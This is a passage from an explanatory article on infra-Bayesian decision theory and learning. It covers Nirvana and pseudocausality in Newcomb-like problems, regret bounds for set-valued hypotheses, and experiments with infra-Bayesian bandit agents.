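Two kinds of change would prevent this. First, the wrong prediction could do less harm. If Anubis still admitted 98% of the agents he expected to misbehave, the misjudged agent's expected utility would be 0.98 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.804, slightly more than the 0.8 it gets when he judges it correctly. Second, the agent could care less about the afterlife relative to Nirvana. If the afterlife were worth 0.01, the agent's expected utility would be 0.01 if Anubis judged it correctly and 0.0109 if he misjudged it.

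### How much a wrong prediction may change

Appel combines these two remedies in a condition called x-pseudocausality, where x is a number above 0 and at most 1. Let Θ(π) again be the set of distributions for an agent that the predictor correctly expects to follow π. If each Θ(π) is a credal set, Θ is x-pseudocausal when, for all policies π and π′ and every μ in Θ(π),

μ(histories that π′ could not produce) ≥ x × min over ν in Θ(π′) of d(μ, ν).

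The left side is the chance that an agent following π′ exposes a wrong prediction of π. On the right, d is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The minimum therefore measures how much the wrong prediction changes what happens. When x is 1, the condition is ordinary pseudocausality.

By Proposition 3 in Appel's article, if Θ is x-pseudocausal and all utilities are between 0 and x, dropping the labels leaves every policy's value unchanged. Suppose a wrong prediction changes the distribution by a distance d. It shifts at most d of the probability away from histories that could have happened with a correct prediction. Those histories have utility at most x, so the loss is at most x × d. The chance of exposing the mistake is at least x × d, and exposing it has utility 1, which makes up for the loss.

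In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin and accurate predictions, the payer and refuser distributions have no histories in common, so their distance is 1. A wrong prediction is revealed whenever the coin lands tails, which has probability 1/2, so the largest possible x is 1/2. The utilities in the mugging are at most 0.45, so the proposition applies, and both policies keep their values.

We can calculate the largest x for the other problems in the same way, using the pair of policies for which a mistake is hardest to expose relative to its effect:

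| Problem | Chance of exposing the mistake | Distance | Largest x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging, fair coin | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual mugging, tails with probability 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Judgement by Anubis | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.011 |
| XOR blackmail | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Transparent Newcomb, 1% errors | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| Transparent Newcomb, no errors | 0 | 1 | none |

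In every row but the last, we can apply the proposition by making the utilities of ordinary outcomes small enough compared with Nirvana's. This doesn't work in the last row, because the agent has no chance of exposing the mistake.

The proposition's condition is often stricter than necessary. When tails has probability 0.1, it requires utilities of at most 0.1, but halving the original utilities is enough. Paying is then worth 0.2125 whether the prediction is right or wrong. In XOR blackmail, the utilities are far above 0.01, yet both policies keep their values because these mistakes don't hurt the agent.

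### Should Nirvana be worth 1 or infinity?

If Nirvana is infinitely good, any chance of exposing a mistake is enough, so the agent can handle every row of the table except the last. But the agent may then care about little besides reaching Nirvana. Suppose it puts a weight of 0.001 on a belief under which some action would certainly be a contradiction. This belief adds at most 0.001 to the action's value if Nirvana is worth 1, but makes that value infinite if Nirvana is infinitely good, whatever the other beliefs predict about the action's consequences.

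Appel and Kosoy's 2020 version gave Nirvana infinite utility and kept other utilities between 0 and 1. It took an environment that depends on the agent's policy and made a copy for each possible policy, with that policy hard-coded. An agent that contradicted the hard-coded policy went to Nirvana. Combining infinite and bounded utilities required many special rules. For example, before an update the agent had to discard members that could have led to Nirvana on a different history, because b would otherwise become infinite. The agent also had to remove Nirvana from its beliefs before averaging them under a prior. A belief function had to meet nine conditions, plus a tenth to be causal or pseudocausal.

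In the 2021 version, Nirvana has the same value as a contradiction, which is either 1 or infinite. Theorem 7 holds in both cases, and five basic conditions replace the nine.

Making Nirvana a reward of 1 in every round after it appears would fit learning theory, which usually works with rewards in each round, but it weakens the incentive when a mistake is exposed late. With the earlier discount factor of 0.9, for example, reaching Nirvana after round 50 adds at most 0.005. The agent could then have reason to fear a wrong prediction that harms it in the first round, even if it were certain to expose the mistake eventually. Giving the whole history a utility of 1 avoids this, but utility is then no longer continuous, because a change arbitrarily far in the future can raise it to 1. Appel left the connection between the two approaches as an open problem.

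### Is it an ad hoc device?

One could fairly object to the 2020 version that nobody would believe in Nirvana, and that Appel and Kosoy introduced it to get the answers they wanted. Appel has since agreed that the trick looked like a hack, but he argues that the 2021 version derives Nirvana. If we start with a set of distributions over histories and rule out those that the agent's policy could not produce, a contradiction automatically gets the highest possible value, and Nirvana turns that contradiction into an observation.

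The derivation shows that Nirvana adds no assumption to the rule for sets of histories. But it can't persuade someone who rejects that rule, and it relies on the agent preparing for the worst case. A related complaint is that someone could just as well add an outcome of minimal utility, a hell the agent enters whenever a prediction is wrong. Under maximin, for each policy, the worst member would then be one that mispredicts it, so all policies would be equally bad and the agent would have no reason to choose one over another.

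However, hell works well for an agent that judges each policy by its best member. These are the values for counterfactual mugging with a fair coin:

| Judge policies by | Value of a contradiction | Pay | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst member | 1 | 0.325 | 0.25 | Pay |
| Worst member | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | Tie |
| Best member | −∞ | 0.325 | 0.25 | Pay |
| Best member | 1 | 0.625 | 0.725 | Refuse |

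A contradiction therefore has to be the outcome that the agent's rule ignores, so the value assigned to it is less arbitrary than it first seems. Kosoy agrees that best-case reasoning with an infinitely bad outcome leads to the same behaviour in Newcomb's problem. She prefers worst-case reasoning because it guarantees at least the calculated value in every environment in the set, and best-case reasoning gives no such guarantee.

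Nirvana limits this guarantee. Suppose the predictor in the mugging mistakes a payer for a refuser, and the payer doesn't receive Nirvana. The payer gets no reward after heads and loses the payment after tails, so its expected utility is ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.225, less than the 0.325 it was counting on. The guarantee is still true, because the set never included an environment with a wrong prediction and no Nirvana, but it protects the agent only if predictions of its policy are correct.

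### Is it zero credence in wrong predictions?

The choices in counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail already showed that the approach isn't equivalent to evidential decision theory. Kosoy says the same in the interview with Filan, where she judges decision theories by how well an agent does across all the situations in which something might predict it.

The objection is also wrong that the agent gives no credence to wrong predictions. Members with wrong predictions stay in the set, and Nirvana only makes them less likely to be the worst case. When one of them is still the worst case, it determines the value the agent assigns. An agent with zero credence in wrong predictions would do better in transparent Newcomb, because it would value taking only the full box at 0.8, while the agent with Nirvana values it at 0.1.

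## What an agent with set-valued beliefs can learn

The guarantees so far assume that the agent already holds a set containing the true environment. An agent that starts with several candidate sets has to learn which of them contain it. The main claim for infra-Bayesianism is that such an agent can learn in cases where an agent with a prior over environments would fail.

### When the true environment is missing from the prior

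Learning theorists call a problem realisable if the agent's prior gives the true environment a positive probability, known as a "grain of truth". Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, explains that in a realisable problem, by a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the agent's predictions of what it will observe under its own policy eventually match the true probabilities. The agent may stay wrong about policies it doesn't try.

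Without a grain of truth, the result depends on luck. Suppose an agent assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and treats every bias as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. If the tosses alternate between heads and tails, this probability settles at 1/2, which is a reasonable summary. But in another of Gelb's examples, the results come in blocks that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After 31 tosses, the agent has seen 21 heads and gives heads a probability of 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 tosses all land tails. By then the agent gives tails a probability of about 2/3, but the next 64 tosses all land heads.

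A misspecified prior can also make an agent miss a regularity it could have used. Suppose the machine's light is green in every odd-numbered round, while a process too complicated for the agent sets it in the even-numbered rounds. The agent's prior gives equal weight to two environments. In P, green is certain in odd rounds and has probability 0.5 in even rounds. In Q, green has probability 0.9 in every round. If 18 of the first 20 even-numbered lights are green, the first 40 lights are about 190 times as probable under Q as under P. The agent now gives green a probability of about 0.9 in the next odd round, so it refuses a bet that costs 0.95 and pays 1 on green, although this bet never loses in odd rounds.

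The set-valued hypothesis "green in odd rounds, anything in even rounds" is true whatever the complicated process does, and it guarantees 0.05 per bet. We could fix the Bayesian's problem here by adding an environment where green is certain in odd rounds and has probability 0.9 in even rounds. But someone has to think of a suitable model for the even rounds, even though the bet doesn't depend on them.

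Gelb also gives an example with an opponent, Omega, an imaginary character who is good at predicting people. Omega picks one of two yes-or-no questions to ask Bob, a Bayesian. Each question is equally likely to have either answer. Bob may decline, or answer and win $1.10 if he is right and lose $1 if he is wrong. He thinks his answer doesn't affect the truth, so the bet looks worth $0.05 to him. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one he gets wrong. On average, he therefore loses 0.75 − 0.25 × 1.10 = $0.475 per bet.

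An agent whose set of probabilities allows Omega to pick the question by any rule declines the bet. It can do better by choosing its answer with a coin that Omega can't predict, because a random answer is right half the time whichever question Omega asks. This guarantees an expected gain of $0.05. Bob has no reason to toss a coin, since he values a fixed answer just as highly.

### Is the truth always missing?

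Gelb argues that the real world is never realisable, because an agent can't hold a hypothesis that is more complex to compute than the agent itself. In the comments, Vinayak Pathak asked why a learner would need to simulate its hypotheses. Suppose a function takes a graph and returns either the size of its largest clique (a group of points that are all linked to each other) or the size of its largest independent set (a group of points with no links between them). Both sizes are hard to compute in general, but the learner can find out which one the function returns by testing it on a graph in which all n points are linked to each other. The clique function returns n, and the other returns 1.

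The reply was that the example is valid but contrived. A class of hypotheses can avoid the problem only if it can be written down, is feasible to learn and includes an exact description of the universe. It seems very unlikely that any class meets all three conditions.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a reason that doesn't depend on simulation. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, and if Bob uses such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false. Finding a natural, general class that contains a strategy for learning to do well against all its members is still an open problem, despite some progress.

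These arguments make a good case that realisability fails, but not that agents need set-valued beliefs. One alternative is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and tries to do as well as the best strategy in a given class. According to Kosoy and Pathak, this is hard to guarantee outside simple prediction tasks. For example, the known guarantee for choosing among finitely many policies gets worse with the square root of their number. With two buttons and two lights, there are 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies over ten rounds.

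A set-valued hypothesis might also need almost as much detail as a full model of the world to be both true and useful. Widening the set is an easy way to make the hypothesis true, but a wide set guarantees little.

### Regret against a worst case

To say whether an agent learns, we compare its reward with what it could have earned had it known more. The difference is called regret. For ordinary hypotheses, the comparison is with the best policy for the true environment. Appel and Kosoy compare the agent instead with the worst-case value of a true hypothesis. Let V(M) be the highest lower expectation that hypothesis M gives to any action in one round. The regret over T rounds is the largest value of

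T × V(M) − (the agent's expected total reward)

in any environment consistent with M.

For example, the hypothesis that button A shows green with probability at least 0.7 guarantees an average of 0.7 green lights per round. If the true probabilities are 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B, an agent that always presses A averages 0.8 per round, which is 0.1 above the guarantee but 0.1 below the best policy.

An agent learns a class of hypotheses if its regret per round tends to zero whichever of them is true. It can also put an ordinary prior over the set-valued hypotheses and aim for low regret averaged over that prior. Its regret when a hypothesis with prior weight w is true is then at most the average divided by w, so it may learn unlikely hypotheses more slowly.

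Irreversible mistakes remain a problem for an agent with set-valued beliefs. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an explanatory article, describes two environments in which the first move sends the agent to heaven or hell forever. The move that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other, so no policy has low regret in both. The theorems below therefore concern problems in which the agent can try again after a mistake.

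### Bounds for bandits and episodes

In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly picks an option, called an arm, and nothing carries over from round to round. Kosoy began this line of results with bandits in which each arm has an unknown credal set. For hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so regret per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to richer problems. Their bounds depend on how much reward an agent may have to give up while its observations can't yet distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. The upper and lower bounds don't match exactly, but they determine which classes allow regret to grow like T raised to a power less than 1. The agent also needs a forecasting method. Averaging past outcomes isn't good enough, because nature's behaviour can change just as the average catches up, as in the doubling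 blocks of coin tosses. Appel and Kosoy instead use a method modelled on a prediction market.

One application is to supra-MDPs, the step-by-step models with credal sets, when they restart after every H steps. With S states, A actions and T episodes, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| Result | Regret over T episodes |
|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues (earlier) | H² × (S × A × T²)^(1/3) |
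| Appel and Kosoy | H × (S³ × A × T)^(1/2) |

With 20 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, these bounds are about 3.4 and 1.3 per episode, out of a maximum reward of 10. After a hundred million episodes, they are about 0.74 and 0.13. The newer bound grows faster with the number of states, so it is smaller only when T exceeds roughly S⁷A/H⁶, which is 2,560 episodes here.

However, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient. They leave open whether any algorithm can achieve √T regret with a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

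### What a fast algorithm can learn

Kosoy and Pathak found such an algorithm for one kind of bandit. Arms are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and the reward is linear in both the arm and the outcome. Each hypothesis is a list of linear equations that link the arm to the average outcome. For example, a hypothesis might fix the sum of two rooms' average temperatures at a number set by the thermostat, without specifying either temperature. The equations must also not be close to a case where their solutions only just touch the ball of outcomes.

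A simple version of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep a region of average outcomes that the agent currently considers possible for each arm, starting with a small one.
2. If some arm has no possible outcome in the region, play that arm. Otherwise, find each arm's lowest reward in the region and play the arm for which it is highest.
3. Play this arm for a block of rounds and average the outcomes.
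4. If the average lies outside the region, enlarge the region to include it.

A small region contains few bad outcomes, so the agent begins with a high opinion of every arm. If an arm does as well as the agent expects, there is little regret. If it does worse, the agent learns something, and the number of such surprises grows only with the logarithm of the block length. The regret of this version grows with T^(2/3). A better version ends a block as soon as the outcomes stray too far, which reduces the regret to √T. Over a million rounds, and leaving out other factors, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000. (Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that they gave their notes.)

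Ordinary linear bandits are a special case of this problem, and no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T for them. So for this class, replacing distributions with sets doesn't change how regret grows with time, apart from logarithmic factors.

The class is narrow, though. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. This excludes an important case, since a simplex is the natural shape when there are finitely many outcomes and each point is a list of their probabilities. The problem is also NP-hard with more complicated equations or with arms that form a general polytope. In these cases, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

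### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that stores the corners of its set of affine measures and updates each of them. The agent handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. As a check, they gave it a single measure in four two-armed bandits, and its choices exactly matched a Bayesian agent's.

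In one test, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It can average up to 0.3 less per round than the better arm would give, while an agent that always pulls arm 1 can average up to 0.5 less. Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesians who were each certain that the two probabilities were at particular endpoints of their ranges. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull arm 2.

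They also tested Newcomb's problem with $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the transparent one. The agent followed the best policy, taking only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55. But it knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

The agent did learn in the "trap bandit". One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is which, but treats "safe" and "risky" as a set of possibilities with no weights. It is compared with a greedy Bayesian agent, which always picks the arm with the highest expected reward, and a Thompson sampling agent, which draws a hypothesis from its current belief and acts as if it were true. Regret here is measured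 against the best policy for the true world.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of "risky" | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 |
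| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than Bayesians with a badly wrong prior, and no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right one. It does much worse in mostly safe worlds. Each choice of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to its regret, so a regret of 39.6 means that it chose that arm 99 times. The agent learns which arm has the higher reward but avoids it in case it is trapped, so it never learns that the arm is safe.

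A single prior can make an agent this cautious. The reported regrets fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm. With those numbers, if "risky" has probability w, the better-paying arm is worth 0.7 − 10w and the other is worth 0.3, so a greedy Bayesian avoids the better-paying arm whenever w is above about 0.04. The Bayesian agents that failed gave "risky" a prior probability of 0.01, and many less extreme priors would have led to the same caution as the set. The experiment shows that using a set saves the designer from choosing w, but earns less reward when the world is safe.

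Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret bounds are still linear, so the bounds don't guarantee that regret per round shrinks. The experiments show that the update rule can be implemented in small problems, but they don't test the √T theorems.

### Is maximin too pessimistic?

The trap bandit illustrates the common objection that most environments aren't adversarial, and that an agent that prepares for the worst will pass up a lot of reward in those environments.

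The learning algorithms are less pessimistic than this suggests, because they apply the worst case only within a hypothesis. An agent whose only hypothesis is that A shows green at least 70% of the time never tries B. But if we add the hypothesis that B shows green at least 95% of the time, and it is true, an agent with low regret on both hypotheses must eventually average about 0.95 green lights per round. Appel and Kosoy point out that when several hypotheses are true at once, such an agent does at least about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees.

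This reply works only if the class contains the favourable hypothesis and the agent can test it without risking too great a loss. In the trap bandit, we could make "safe" and "risky" two separate hypotheses instead of one set. The agent would have to pull the higher-reward arm to find out which was true, and in risky worlds it would sometimes lose 1,000. The designer decides what goes into one set, and so chooses whether the agent learns about a danger or simply guards against it.

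### Sets that are too wide to learn

Philosophers use the term "belief inertia" for a different problem. Suppose your set contains every prior over the bias of a coin, and you condition each of them on 100 heads in a row. The probability of another head still ranges from almost 0 to 1, because some priors are weighted so heavily toward tails that 100 heads barely change them. For example, a prior equivalent to 1 imaginary head and 10,000 imaginary tails gives heads a probability of 101/10,101, or about 0.01, after the 100 heads. More extreme priors give even lower probabilities.

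One remedy is to limit the strength of the priors. If each prior counts as two imaginary tosses, split in any way between heads and tails, then after 100 heads the probability of heads on the next toss ranges from 100/102 to 1. But two is an arbitrary choice, much like the choice of a precise prior's strength.

The inertia remains even when the agent updates with b, the guaranteed utility of an affine measure. For example, suppose a bet costs 0.5 and pays 1 on heads. Under the widest set, the plan "bet only after 100 heads" has a slightly negative lower expectation, because the coin might be biased towards tails and still land heads 100 times. The expected loss is at most about 10⁻³³, but refusing to bet guarantees 0, so a maximin agent refuses.

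The inertia disappears if each possible bias is a separate hypothesis. If heads has probability 0.9, each bet has an expected gain of 0.4, so an agent that kept refusing to bet would have a regret of 0.4 per round. To keep its regret low on every hypothesis, the agent has to start betting once the evidence favours heads. The inertia therefore comes from putting all the possible biases in a single set, even though the agent could learn the bias.

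Designers sometimes want inertia. In the test with changing probabilities, the infra-Bayesian agent keeps pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 has given higher rewards for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its rewards. But if the probabilities are actually fixed, the agent can lose 0.3 per round forever.

### Is the target too easy?

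Regret against a worst case is easier to keep low than regret against the best policy, as Kosoy and Pathak say when comparing their setting with a related one. An agent whose only hypothesis is "anything can happen" has no regret whatever it does, because under that hypothesis no policy can guarantee more than the lowest possible reward. The significance of a low regret bound therefore depends on the hypotheses it covers. If every hypothesis is a single environment, the bound is an ordinary regret bound.

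The main argument for the easier target is that harder ones can take too long to meet. Suppose each episode consists of 20 presses, and nature gives a reward only after one secret sequence. The agent may have to try about a million sequences to find it. The best fixed sequence in hindsight earns the reward in every episode, so an agent judged against it has high regret for a long time. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem by Tian and colleagues showing that, in a family of robust MDPs, this kind of regret must grow exponentially with episode length. Against the hypothesis that nature may give or withhold the reward arbitrarily, the agent has no regret, because in the worst case there is never a reward.

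Pathak proposed a target between the two. Let C be a credal set of priors over environments, and let R(π, μ) be the ordinary regret of policy π in environment μ. The agent then tries to keep

max over ζ in C of E_{μ∼ζ}[ R(π, μ) ]

low. If C contains a single prior, this is average regret under that prior. If it contains every prior, it is the regret in the worst environment. But R still compares the agent with the best policy for each environment, so the agent has to learn as much as before about the environment it is in. Pathak agreed, after a reply, that this doesn't help when the true environment is too complex to learn.

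In some problems, though, an agent can meet the harder target without the hypotheses. With finitely many arms, the Exp3 algorithm has √T regret against the best fixed arm in hindsight, without any beliefs about the environment. If a true hypothesis guarantees 0.7 per round for some arm, the best fixed arm earns at least that much on average, so Exp3 also has low regret against the hypothesis. An agent at the two-button machine can therefore secure the 0.7 without knowing about the guarantee. Set-valued hypotheses are more useful when there are too many arms to try one by one and the agent can learn about some arms from what it observes after choosing another.
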